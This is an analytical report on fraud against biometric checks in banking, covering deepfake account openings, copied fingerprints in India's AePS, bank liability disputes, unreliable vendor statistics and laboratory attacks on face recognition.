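By 2022 China's financial industry was using face recognition tens of millions of times a day to verify identity, according to Caixin Global's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022). A Beijing resident named Li lost money despite these checks. In June 2021 she took a call from someone who claimed to be a police officer and questioned her about money laundering. To prove her innocence, she moved money into a new account at the Bank of Communications, and fraudsters emptied it. Li told Caixin Global that 430,000 yuan, about $60,700, had disappeared within minutes, although face recognition should have verified the transfer.

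A stranger deceived Li into moving her savings, which a face check could not have prevented because she was moving them herself. In a separate failure, the bank's system then let the money leave after face checks passed in her name. Chance resemblance probably doesn't explain why those checks passed, since the fraudsters had picked her in advance and needed to match her in particular.

The first court to hear the dispute found the bank not liable. In August 2022, MLex's *China's Bank of Communications is responsible for facial-recognition scam* reported that Li had appealed to the Beijing Financial Court. Lawyers expected the appeal to clarify whether financial institutions can be responsible for such thefts, but there seems to be no public report of its outcome. Under the one known ruling, Li bore the whole loss, apart from anything the police may have recovered.

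That ruling has some justification, since Li followed a caller's instructions and a bank cannot listen in on its customers' phone calls. But the loss also resulted from a failure of the face check. The bank chose that check, decided how strict to make it and was the only party able to improve it. Dividing the loss would reflect both causes and give the bank a financial reason to fix the check, which it lacks if customers pay for every failure.

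Later Chinese cases involved much smaller sums. A man in Nanjing bought personal data on 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 victims' accounts on a financial platform, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. He stole 15,996 yuan, an average of about 700 yuan per victim, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. The number of accounts he tried is unknown, so his success rate can't be calculated.

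In August 2026, state television reported that a court in Changsha had jailed a student named Wu for taking more than 50,000 yuan over four months. According to Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*, Wu got past a payment platform's face check with AI-generated images, but he also needed authentication codes that his accomplices had tricked victims into giving up. He repaid at least part of the money, and the court took his efforts to compensate the victims into account when it sentenced him to a year and ten months.

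These cases do not make face checks a failure overall. At 30 million checks a day, the industry would run about 11 billion a year, so even 1,000 successful attacks in a year would amount to only one in 11 million checks. Such a low rate does not reduce the loss to a victim like Li, but it is one reason a bank could afford to refund her.

### Copied fingerprints in India

India's Aadhaar Enabled Payment System (AePS) lets people withdraw cash or make payments with a fingerprint and their Aadhaar number, the national identity number that the government links to their biometrics. They need no card or PIN, and often use the system through a bank's local agent. From January to November 2024, about 400 million customers made 5.4 billion transactions worth $32.27 billion, according to *Frauds the Achilles heel of AePS transactions* (2025), by the consultancy MSC. The average transaction was about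 $6. MSC notes that most users have low or moderate incomes and that migrants and day labourers came to depend on the system for cash during the COVID-19 pandemic.

India's home ministry told a parliamentary committee that criminals had used copies of people's fingerprints to withdraw money from their accounts through Aadhaar-enabled payments, according to Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud*. This is a presentation attack, and it requires no mistake by the account holder. Biometric Update's *Indian PM warned of rising Aadhaar payment fraud* reports that John Brittas, a member of parliament, wrote to the prime minister that the victims were often among the most vulnerable people in society.

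The Indian government has no separate count of these thefts. When asked about them in parliament, the Ministry of Home Affairs gave only the number of complaints about all AePS fraud (*Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud*, 2024). The bank figures in the table come from another parliamentary reply, the Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

| What officials counted | Period | Cases | Amount |
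|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' complaints about AePS fraud | Up to July 2024 | About 29,000 | Not stated |
| AePS and other Aadhaar frauds that banks confirmed | April 2024 to March 2025 | 366 | ₹3.2 million |
| AePS and other Aadhaar frauds that banks confirmed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 3,319 | ₹21.9 million |

The ninefold rise in the last two rows is not good evidence that fraud grew ninefold. In July 2024 the Reserve Bank of India changed its reporting rules, and banks now report only payment cases they conclude were frauds committed on the bank. Between the same two years, total reported digital payment frauds fell from 144,855 to 5,997, a drop far too steep to reflect a real decline in crime.

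The complaint figures are also hard to reconcile. India's cybercrime centre found that AePS accounted for 11% of online financial scams in 2023, and its helpline received 1.3 million complaints about such fraud that year, according to Biometric Update's *India's Aadhaar payment system AePS sees rising financial fraud cases*. If 11% of those complaints involved AePS, there were about 143,000 AePS cases in 2023 alone, almost five times the total the home ministry gave a year later. The two figures must be based on different definitions or different sets of complaints.

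The bank figures are more useful for showing who is harmed. In the year to March 2026, AePS and other Aadhaar frauds made up 55% of the confirmed cases but 6% of the money lost. The average loss was about ₹6,600. Though small for a bank, that sum is many times larger than a typical AePS transaction and could be a serious loss for a day labourer.

### Liveness checks, caps and refunds

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, introduced a machine-learning liveness check for fingerprints on 28 February 2023. Three weeks later, the government assured parliament that the check would detect and stop any attempt with a fake finger (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication*, 2023). The protection was not yet universal, because a few organisations had asked for more time to adapt their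 applications.

The assurance was too strong, since no test can rule out every kind of fake, and the ministry gave no measured error rate. AePS fraud continued after the check was introduced, but that does not prove that copied fingerprints still work, because the official counts include other frauds, such as a dishonest agent cheating a customer who scans their own finger. To settle this, officials would have to record how each fraud got past the fingerprint check.

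Other measures limit the damage whether or not the liveness check works. The National Payments Corporation of India, which operates AePS, has capped cash withdrawals and merchant payments at a combined ₹50,000 a month. It also advised banks to let customers switch AePS debits on and off and to disable the service for some kinds of account. Agents must now pass their own biometric check for every transaction, which should make dishonest agents easier to trace. Switching off the service is the most complete protection, but it is of little use to someone with no other convenient way to get cash.

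Victims may recover some of their money. Reserve Bank instructions from 2017 limit customers' losses from unauthorised transactions, in some cases to nothing. The finance ministry's 2026 reply also describes a new payment for victims of small digital frauds, which covers 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower. A qualifying customer who lost the average ₹6,600 would get back about ₹5,600, and one who lost a full month's limit of ₹50,000 would get back half. The payment is sensibly designed for poor customers because it promises quick relief, but each victim can receive it only once.

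UIDAI is also moving some customers away from fingerprints. According to a reply published by the Parliament of India, old age and manual labour can wear fingerprints down, and UIDAI promotes face and iris checks for residents with this problem. These residents often depend on AePS, and a false rejection leaves them without cash. Face approval should therefore help many honest customers. Its effect on fraud is harder to predict, because a criminal can find a picture of a face more easily than a usable copy of a fingerprint, so more depends on the liveness check. The fraud figures to March 2026 do not separate face from fingerprint approvals, so they cannot be used to determine which effect is larger.

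### Vietnam's face check for larger transfers

In July 2024 Vietnam began requiring banks to verify a customer's face through the phone's camera before completing transactions of 10 million dong (about $380) or more. Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* reports that the number of fraudulent accounts fell by 72% after the rule took effect.

The article gives no source or period for the 72% figure, which refers to accounts rather than the amount stolen. A large fall is still plausible. Criminals who move stolen money need accounts in other people's names, and they often pay strangers to open them. Before the rule, anyone with the login details could operate such an account from anywhere. With a face check, the registered holder must be available for each large transfer, or the criminals must defeat the check. Either adds considerable work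 for a group that runs hundreds of accounts.

In a 2025 case, police in Vietnam's Ninh Binh province arrested 14 people whom they accuse of laundering 1 trillion dong, about $38 million, from a gambling website. According to the police, the group paid local people to open bank accounts and supply recordings of their faces, then used AI to pass the banks' checks without involving the account holders again. Police described it as the first recorded case in Vietnam of criminals using fake face scans to launder money.

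Police say 1 trillion dong passed through the accounts, but this sum should not be counted as customers' losses. The account holders cooperated at first, and the article does not mention any of them losing savings. But police froze about 1,000 accounts, and people who rented out their names may now have to explain payments they knew nothing about. The laundering mostly harms people other than the account holders, so this false accept is hard to compare with the theft from Li.

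A second case, from June 2026, appears to have harmed account holders directly. Nguyễn Tiến Đạt and accomplices illegally accessed and traded more than 1,000 bank accounts after defeating face checks, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026). The source is another AI-generated summary, which mentions significant theft but gives no amount. It describes interference with phone cameras, which would make this an injection attack. Vietnam requires banks' online services to meet the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attack detection, but that standard does not cover injection attacks.

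Neither case shows that the rule was a mistake. If it did cut fraudulent accounts by 72%, Vietnam would have far fewer of them than before, even if criminals operated all the rest by defeating the face check. A criminal who defeats the check gets no further than one who faced no check, as long as the bank has not dropped another safeguard in exchange. The customer can still end up worse off if the bank treats the match as proof that the customer made the payment and refuses a refund.

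### Voice login

Some banks have let customers identify themselves by voice on the telephone. In 2017 a BBC reporter set up voice recognition on an HSBC account, and the system accepted his non-identical twin, who imitated him. The brother could see balances and recent transactions but could not withdraw money. The test showed that a determined impostor could pass, but one success by a close relative does not give an error rate. Software that copies voices has since become far better and more widely available. Voice is still a candidate for identity checks in finance, and *Advancing AI-Enhanced Financial Security* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews it alongside face and medical biometrics. Banks rarely publish their login rules, so it is unclear how many still accept a voice alone. Those that do are taking an unnecessary risk, since they could ask for confirmation in the customer's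 app before letting a caller move money.

News reports often confuse attacks on these login systems with a different fraud, in which criminals imitate a manager to deceive an employee. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes several examples. In 2019 an employee of a British subsidiary made an emergency payment after a call in what sounded like the German chief executive's voice. In 2024 someone in Hong Kong authorised transfers of about $25.6 million after a video conference in which every other participant was fake. In both cases the employee, not a biometric system, accepted the fake voice or face, and the employee had the authority to pay. A better voice-matching algorithm at the bank would not have prevented either fraud, but calling back on a known number might have prevented both.

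### Disputing a payment that a face approved

A customer who denies making a card payment can point to a stolen card or a copied number. After a disputed biometric payment, the customer still has the face or finger, and the bank has a log entry of a match. The customer has to explain how somebody else produced that match, usually without access to the bank's software, its records or the attacker's equipment. Li had this difficulty, and so does an Indian villager who learns that a withdrawal in another district was approved by fingerprint.

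The log entry shows only that the software accepted a sample. A low false match rate is weak evidence that a customer who disputes a payment is lying or mistaken, because false accepts can be rare among all payments but common among disputed ones. Suppose customers approve 100 million payments by face and criminals defeat the check in another 200. Suppose also that customers dispute 300 payments they really made, because they forgot them or hope for a refund, and that all 200 victims complain. The bank then receives 500 disputes, and 40% of them involve fraud, even though only about one payment in 500,000 was fraudulent.

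A payment can be unauthorised even when the biometric match is correct. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Inadequate security left bank liable for customer's $56,000 loss* (2024) describes a New Zealand customer, Randolph, whose son knew the passcode to his phone. In 2022 the son added his own face to Face ID, used it to open his father's banking app and made 26 transactions totalling $56,000. The app required no further authentication. Face ID had correctly recognised an enrolled face, but the bank could not tell from that result whose face it was. The bank refused to reimburse Randolph, but the ombudsman found the bank liable because its security was inadequate.

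The decision put the loss on the bank, which could most easily have prevented it. A bank can require a fresh login after the faces enrolled on a phone change, or ask for a second form of approval when payments suddenly become large or frequent. Customers can protect their passcodes but cannot add these safeguards to the app.

Banks reasonably worry that if they had to refund every disputed biometric payment, some customers would deny payments they had made, and families could share the proceeds. Other evidence is usually more useful than the face match in settling these disputes. A new device, an unfamiliar location or a recent change of enrolment would support the customer, while a payment from the usual phone to a regular payee would support the bank. Since the bank holds most of this information, it should have to produce it before it can rely on the match.

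Refund rules can also give a logged face match more weight than it deserves. They commonly distinguish unauthorised payments, which somebody else makes, from authorised ones, which customers make themselves, sometimes because a fraudster has deceived them. Customers often have less protection for authorised payments. A successful face match makes a payment look authorised, and so does any earlier step that the customer took under a fraudster's influence. Li's case involved both kinds of payment, because she moved the money to the new account herself and somebody else then took it out. A court that looks mainly at the customer's own transfer will tend to blame the customer, while one that looks at the later withdrawal will examine the bank's check.

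### A face cannot be reissued

A bank can replace a stolen card within days, but it cannot issue a new face, and a person has only ten fingers, some of which may be too worn to use. Biometric Update's *China's central bank puts restrictions on using biometrics for identification* reports that Li Xiaojie, general manager of the China Financial Certification Authority, made this point at a forum in 2015, when banks were considering face recognition for opening accounts. The authority now takes part in face checks itself. Under Standard Chartered's *Authorization Letter for Disclosure of Personal Information* (2025), customers in China allow the bank to send the authority their name, identity number and face image when they transfer money by phone.

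People can use a different password for each account, but not a different face, so a copy that a criminal makes for one service may also work at another with a similar check. The victim has no way to find out which services those are. Criminals can also buy facial images. Besides the Nanjing case, Biometric Update's *China's Supreme Court releases facial recognition violation cases in crackdown* describes a man who bought the facial images of about 130 people and used software to get into online gaming accounts.

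Some systems can transform biometric features before storing them. After a database leak, the operator can change the transformation and replace the stored templates, which makes the stolen ones useless. This does not protect against a good imitation of the customer's face, because the system will process the imitation in the same way as the real face and should still find a match.

The comparison with a stolen password can also overstate the danger. A password protects an account only while it is secret, but faces were never secret, so a well-designed check relies on a liveness check, and often on the customer's registered phone as well, to establish that the real person is present. If criminals learn to defeat one liveness check, the bank can improve it, and the customer can use face recognition again. The danger is greatest where a fingerprint or face is enough by itself, as in an AePS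 withdrawal, and where the customer cannot switch to another method.

Customers need a way to suspend the use of a compromised biometric. Aadhaar holders can lock their biometrics, which blocks checks that rely on them, and bank customers with AePS may be able to turn off AePS debits. Both steps are much like cancelling a card, except that the biometric can't be replaced. Customers need another way to pay while the block is in place, and banks that promote face or fingerprint approval should keep one available.

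## Bank accounts opened with altered selfies

People can have a bank stop accepting their compromised face or fingerprint only if they know they have an account there. An impostor can open an account in someone's name at a bank that person has never used, and the person may not find out until the police or a debt collector calls. The bank has no photograph of the real person on file. Its app typically asks the applicant for a picture of an identity document and a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Because the applicant supplies both pictures, a match shows only that the faces in them look alike.

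Criminals have passed such checks with deepfakes, which are pictures, video or sound that AI has created or altered. The check fails at enrolment, as apparently happened at Clear, so the impostor's later logins look normal.

### The ABN AMRO accounts

In 2025 a man from Amsterdam opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks. He used doctored images of his own face to get past the bank's check comparing a selfie with an identity document, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, which covers a court hearing in March 2026. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy at the advertiser's request.

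Banks often tell customers to guard such copies. ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking*, a survey of 1,000 people, found that 47% of young adults kept a copy of their identity document online, compared with 35% of people aged 35 and over. Deleting those copies is sensible, but it would not have protected the flat-hunters, who knowingly handed one over for what they thought was a good reason. Honest landlords and employers ask for copies too, so a bank should not treat having a copy as evidence of identity.

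The fraud went on for months before it was discovered through an application that paired a woman's document with a selfie showing a man's face. The bank's investigation then uncovered the other accounts. According to iProov (2026), which sells face checks, the bank's team noticed the mismatch. It is not public whether the software had already accepted that application.

One such mistake in nearly 50 accounts is a low rate. If each account carried a 1 in 47 chance of a similar mistake, someone who opened only five would have about a 90% chance of making none. The bank might still find those accounts in other ways, such as when a fraud victim reports where the money went, but an impostor who was more careful or opened fewer accounts could easily have gone unnoticed for longer.

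The man told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. Criminals do recruit people under false pretences, so his story was possible, but it did not explain why several of the photographs and documents were on his phone or why he had transferred money to some of the accounts. iProov adds that officers found debit cards and PINs for several accounts in his car, and that cameras had recorded him depositing large amounts of cash.

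The court ordered further investigation in March and convicted him on 17 June 2026. It sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). Van Dijke's report for the broadcaster RTL, *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (2026), gives the same sentence. NOS put the number of accounts at 47, one more than the court had heard in March. The man must also pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Prosecutors had requested about half that, €6,240, in March.

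### Lost identity cards in Hong Kong

In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people on suspicion of opening bank accounts with at least 21 identity cards that their owners had reported lost. The group made 44 applications, of which 30 succeeded. Police were still investigating how the group had obtained the cards. The fullest account of the police briefing is a local newspaper report, SCMP's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025).

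In half of the successful applications, the group had blended a member's face with the cardholder's photograph on the card, much like the morphs in fraudulently obtained passports. In the other half, it had replaced the cardholder's photograph with the member's, so the faces matched without a deepfake.

iProov describes the Hong Kong method as the same one used against ABN AMRO, but the reports point to an important difference. In Amsterdam the man altered his selfies. In Hong Kong, police say, the group altered the picture on the document and then uploaded the scammer's selfie. iProov recommends liveness detection, which might have stopped the Amsterdam selfies. It could well have accepted the Hong Kong applicants, who were real people with unaltered faces.

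The group succeeded in 30 of 44 applications, or 68%. The true rate would probably lie between 53% and 80% if these were a random sample of such attempts, but they were not. One group made all of them and reused the same cards, so a bank that accepted one application was likely to accept the next. Police also learned about this group because they caught it. They might never have investigated a group that failed at every bank, and might not yet have caught one that always succeeded.

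The figure also doesn't measure how often either method worked, because police did not say how many of the 14 failures involved blended photographs and how many involved replaced ones. Blending could have worked in anywhere from 52% of attempts (15 of 29), if all 14 failures involved it, to 100%, if none did. The same range applies to replacement.

An earlier Hong Kong case had a very different success rate. According to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*, a group used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications. Lenders granted four of the loans, or about 4%. Many of the rest may have failed for reasons unrelated to the face check, since lenders also look at income and credit history. The success rate for opening accounts can't be calculated because the number of failed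 attempts is unknown.

### A certificate issuer in Spain

Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia in August 2026, according to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026). They accuse him of impersonating people to obtain digital certificates, which let the holder prove their identity online and sign documents with legal effect. He allegedly made 38 attempts in the names of 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). The company that issued the certificates checked applicants over live video. During one check, his face-changing software failed briefly, revealing his real face.

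There is no public figure for how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Identity Fraud Uncovered in Spain* (2026), an automated news summary, says that he succeeded "multiple times" but gives no number or evidence. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), also AI-generated, mentions only attempts, in more than 30 names. Anywhere from none to 37 could have succeeded, since the glitch ruined at least one attempt. With 38 attempts and 30 names, some attempts must have been repeats, which suggests that not every first try worked.

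Even a few successes could do a lot of damage, because a certificate works with many organisations. Montes (2026), in *Desarticulado en Huelva un entramado criminal acusado de defraudar 150.000 euros*, describes a separate case in which police in southern Spain arrested three people who allegedly used certificates stolen from more than 70 victims to defraud the state employment service of €150,000, or roughly €2,000 per victim. That group took existing certificates instead of passing face checks to get new ones, but an impostor who obtained new certificates could use them in the same way.

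### Face, camera and document

A remote identity check has to establish several separate facts, and confirming one is not evidence for the others. The table shows how these facts apply to the ABN AMRO case, the April 2025 arrests in Hong Kong and the Murcia case.

| What a check tests | What a pass establishes | ABN AMRO | Hong Kong | Murcia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | The two pictures look like the same person | Passed with altered selfies | Passed with altered documents | Number of passes not public |
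| Live presence | A real person is in front of the camera | Not known whether the app tested it | Could have passed, since the group's members were real people | A real person was on the video call |
| Integrity of the camera feed | Nobody changed the picture after the camera took it | Not known whether the app tested it | Could have passed with an unaltered selfie | The man allegedly altered his face during the call |
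| Validity of the document | An authority issued it, nobody has altered it, and it is still valid | Details of real people, some from copies | Altered cards that owners had reported lost | Forged documents, according to police |

As with passport morphs, the matching software may have worked correctly in all of these frauds. A better algorithm would help only against poor alterations.

A live video call does not establish what the camera saw, even though it seems much safer than an uploaded selfie. The man in Murcia was present and could respond to an operator, but the picture that reached the company was false, at least until his software failed. Detecting a false picture requires a separate check on the camera feed.

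iProov attributes the ABN AMRO fraud to a lack of advanced liveness detection. It also acknowledges that public reports do not explain how the altered selfies reached the bank, which makes its diagnosis premature. If the man uploaded finished pictures, the app needed to insist on a live capture. If he altered the camera feed, an ordinary liveness check might have missed it. Other companies draw other lessons. Henry Patishman, an executive at the identity verification company Regula, stresses the combination of real documents, a real person and a slightly altered selfie. Mitek's *Cerrando el círculo*, a brochure from another seller of identity checks, argues that liveness alone is no longer enough. The Hong Kong case supports Mitek on this point, though Mitek has its own products to sell.

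The document check was the most important failure in Hong Kong. Technology specialist Francis Fong explained in Ma's *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that banks there do not hold all residents' identity data, so they cannot compare an applicant's face with an official photograph. A forged card and a matching selfie can therefore pass. Ma reports that experts urged banks to verify new customers through a government platform. Checking whether a card had been reported lost could have stopped all 44 applications, provided the owners had reported the cards before the group used them. Software that inspects a picture of a card for alterations is less reliable because it makes errors.

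The flat-hunters in the Netherlands still had their real passports and identity cards, so a list of lost documents would not have protected them. An app that reads the document's chip would have protected them better, because the applicant needs the document itself and the chip contains a photograph that the issuing authority has signed. Such an app would not help when a criminal has stolen the document and resembles its owner. It would also exclude honest applicants whose phones cannot read chips, though a bank could invite them to a branch.

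A bank can also ask for evidence that does not involve a face. When ABN AMRO first let people open accounts on their phones, it required a selfie, a document and a one-cent payment through the Dutch payment system iDEAL, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. A payment like this usually comes from an account at a bank that has already checked the customer. The court reports about the 2025 accounts do not mention such a payment.

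### Who pays for a false account

The people impersonated may lose no money, but they can spend months proving that an account is not theirs. Hong Kong police warned people who rent or lend out their accounts that the account holder may face criminal charges if somebody uses the account to launder money. A person who never opened the account has a complete defence but first has to convince the investigators. The selfie stored by the bank may help, as in Hong Kong, where it showed the scammer and so supports the victim's story and identifies a suspect. In the ABN AMRO case, the altered selfies resembled the victims, so they could count against them.

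The Hong Kong group also used its accounts to borrow money and make credit card purchases worth HK$860,000, about US$111,000. The lenders lose that money if they accept that the person whose identity it used was not involved. Until then, they have a loan agreement in that person's name, apparently supported by a passed identity check.

The court awarded ABN AMRO less than €300 in compensation per account. That excludes any costs the court did not award, and the man may be unable to pay. Still, a bank that considered only losses of this size would have little reason to slow down every honest applicant with a stricter check. Regulators can give banks a stronger reason by fining them. The Dutch central bank fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million under the anti-money-laundering law in a separate matter, according to DNB's *Update FATF-warning lists November 2026* (2026). The fine was about 650 times the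 compensation for all 47 accounts.

The largest losses may fall on people who had no part in the face check. According to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), criminals used the ABN AMRO accounts partly for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move money. The caller needs a receiving account that does not lead back to the criminals, such as one in a stranger's name. No public report gives the amount that went through the 47 accounts.

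In a Dutch dispute from the same month, two people had lost €59,000 to a caller posing as a bank employee, more than four times what the court awarded ABN AMRO. The dispute has no known link to these accounts. Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, found that a bank does not in principle have to compensate customers who transfer the money themselves, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geen vergoeding bank bij bankhelpdeskfraude Kifid-uitspraak* (2026). In another case, Kifid's *Uitspraak 2026-0775* (2026), a customer argued that ABN AMRO should have stopped suspicious payments. Kifid held that unusual or large payments were not enough to show that the bank had actually known of the fraud.

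Both disputes concern the bank that sent the money. The case for making a bank share the loss is stronger when the money went into an account it had opened for an impostor. As in Li's dispute with her bank in Beijing, only the bank that ran the identity check could have improved it. Banks might then turn away more honest applicants, which is a real drawback. But now a weak check at one bank can cause losses for another bank's customers, and the first bank may never hear about them.

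A later Hong Kong case involved far larger sums. According to SCMP, police arrested 22 people over accounts that a group had allegedly opened with altered pictures of lost identity cards, and suspected the group of laundering more than HK$190 million (about US$24 million). The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate* says the people arrested included numerous holders of dummy accounts, so some of the money may have passed through accounts that real customers had lent out rather than accounts opened by impostors.

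### Vendors' counts of attacks

Most figures on the growth of these attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. iProov, for example, reports that injection attacks on Apple's iOS rose by 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Its account of the ABN AMRO case doesn't give a starting number, so the rise could be from 4 attacks to about 50 or from 4,000 to about 50,000.

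A vendor can count only the attacks that its own product notices:

attacks counted = attacks made × share aimed at the vendor's customers × share the product detects

If the number of attacks doubled while the share aimed at the vendor's customers and the share its product detects each grew 2.5-fold, the vendor's count would rise 12.5-fold. Both increases in share are plausible at a growing company that keeps improving its software. A single persistent group can also produce thousands of attempts.

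These figures are useful as a warning that a kind of attack exists, and vendors see attempts that never reach the police. But they mostly describe attacks that failed. When an altered selfie passes, the system records a new customer, so a product that missed every attack would report none. iProov writes that vendors' claims to resist attacks are marketing unless independent, accredited tests support them, and its own threat statistics deserve the same caution.

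Vendors' numbers can look more authoritative once a public body repeats them. *Fraudes con IA*, a set of slides from Banco de España, Spain's central bank, gives 8 million deepfakes in 2025, a 3,000% rise in fraud in 2023 and an average loss of $500,000 per incident. The slide cites a security company's blog for all three figures. The deepfake count and the average loss cannot describe the same events, because 8 million losses of $500,000 would total $4 trillion. The slides define a deepfake as any video, image or audio created or modified with AI, and they list films and medicine among the legitimate uses, so a count of deepfakes is a poor measure of fraud.

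Mitek's brochure has a similar problem. It says that 9% of digital fraud attempts succeed and extrapolates this to 3.7 million victims in Spain in 2025. That total is 9% of about 41 million people, roughly the country's whole adult population, yet only 52% of the consumers in Mitek's figures had experienced an attempt. If 52% of adults had each faced one attempt, there would be about 1.9 million victims. These figures cover digital fraud in general, not just attacks on face checks, and include many scams that involve no biometrics.

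Police figures, by contrast, are too low because they leave out fraud that nobody discovers or reports. Hong Kong's security chief listed only three deepfake cases in more than a year, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. One of those cases was the group with the 90 loan applications, so a single police case can contain dozens of attempts that a vendor would count separately. The Dutch police received almost 70,000 reports of online fraud in 2023, according to Politie's *Fenomeenbeeld online fraude*, but sorted them by type of fraud, which doesn't show how many of the receiving accounts belonged to impostors.

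Broader crime totals also cannot show whether fraud with altered faces increased twelvefold. Kong reports in *Hong Kong records HK$3.6 billion in cybercrime losses* that the city's losses from technology crime rose by 18% in the first seven months of 2025, while the number of cases fell. Fraud with altered faces could have grown twelvefold from a small base without visibly changing the total.

Banks could measure successful attacks directly by rechecking the holders of a random sample of accounts recently opened by app, using a stronger method such as a branch visit. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an impostor, a sample of 30,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Most impostors would not turn up, so the bank would also have to investigate absences. This would be expensive for one bank, but several could share the work and publish a combined rate without revealing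 whose check was weakest.

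## Laboratory attacks on face recognition and their results outside the laboratory

The altered selfies and documents in the Amsterdam and Hong Kong frauds worked because they resembled somebody. Researchers have also developed adversarial attacks, which exploit the way a neural network turns a face into a template. A pattern on a pair of glasses may look meaningless to a person but change the template enough for the software to report a different identity. Published success rates for attacks on face recognition range from almost zero to 100%, largely because the test conditions differ. The most important differences are which model the researchers tested, what threshold they used, whether they tested live people or stored images, and whether the system had presentation attack detection (PAD).

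### Impersonation, evasion and transfer

Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish attackers by their goals. In an impersonation attack, the attacker wants the software to accept them as somebody else. In an obfuscation attack, which other researchers call evasion or dodging, the attacker wants the software not to recognise them. Impersonating a chosen person is harder because the attacker's new template has to be close to that person's, while an evader's only has to be far enough from their original one.

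Only impersonation produces a false accept at a door or a bank. Evasion can defeat a watch list, but on a phone it only locks the owner out, so a high evasion rate is not evidence that a stranger could get in.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. In a black-box test, the attacker lacks this access and often develops the attack on a different model, hoping it will also work on the target. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that real-world attackers may not have white-box access, because developers usually keep their models' parameters private.

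### Patterned eyeglass frames

At a real checkpoint, attackers control only their appearance and cannot edit the image directly. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that changing their appearance could be enough to fool face recognition. Three of the researchers stood in front of a camera wearing eyeglass frames with computed patterns, and each tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on each of two models. The researchers had trained both models themselves and knew them completely. One model recognised 10 people and the other 143, and neither included presentation attack detection (PAD).

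| Wearer | People the model recognised | Photographs in which the target was the model's best guess | Photographs that also passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The last column, which shows results with a threshold, is more relevant to access control, because a system without one accepts its best guess however poor the match. The researchers chose thresholds at which the models still recognised about 92% of genuine pictures and wrongly accepted almost no undisguised impostors. At these thresholds, two of the six pairings succeeded every time and two failed every time. Success depended on who was imitating whom, but three wearers are too few to estimate how often a random pairing would work.

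The room had no outside windows, and the wearers stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions. The researchers reasonably considered these conditions realistic for a door inside a building, but acknowledged that the attack would be harder against a street camera.

They also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without knowing its model. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. However, they submitted altered digital images instead of wearing the glasses in front of a camera, and they had set up the service to choose among only ten people. The experiment shows that a commercial matcher could be vulnerable even if its developer keeps the model secret, but it doesn't show that someone wearing the glasses could have fooled a Face++ camera.

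### Master faces

A master face is a single picture that matches many people, so the attacker needs to know nothing about the victim, whereas the eyeglass attack imitates one chosen person. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, reported that nine computer-generated faces could match 40% to 60% of the people in a public collection of 5,749. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, nine ordinary faces would match about 0.9% of people. If the result held for deployed systems, a thief would have a good chance of passing as a complete stranger within a few attempts.

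The test compared stored images, with no camera and no presentation attack detection. The researchers attacked three models, each at a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000 or at the model's recommended threshold. They had developed the nine faces on the same models and the same 5,749 people that they used to count the matches. When they used different people for development and testing, coverage was 17% to 22%, according to Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*.

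Terhörst and colleagues tested the published master faces, along with similar images from another research group, on six newer models and three collections of photographs. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people. An ordinary stranger's face would match about 0.1% of photographs at that threshold, and a somewhat larger share of people where the collection has several photographs of each person. The master faces therefore performed about as well as an ordinary stranger's face would.

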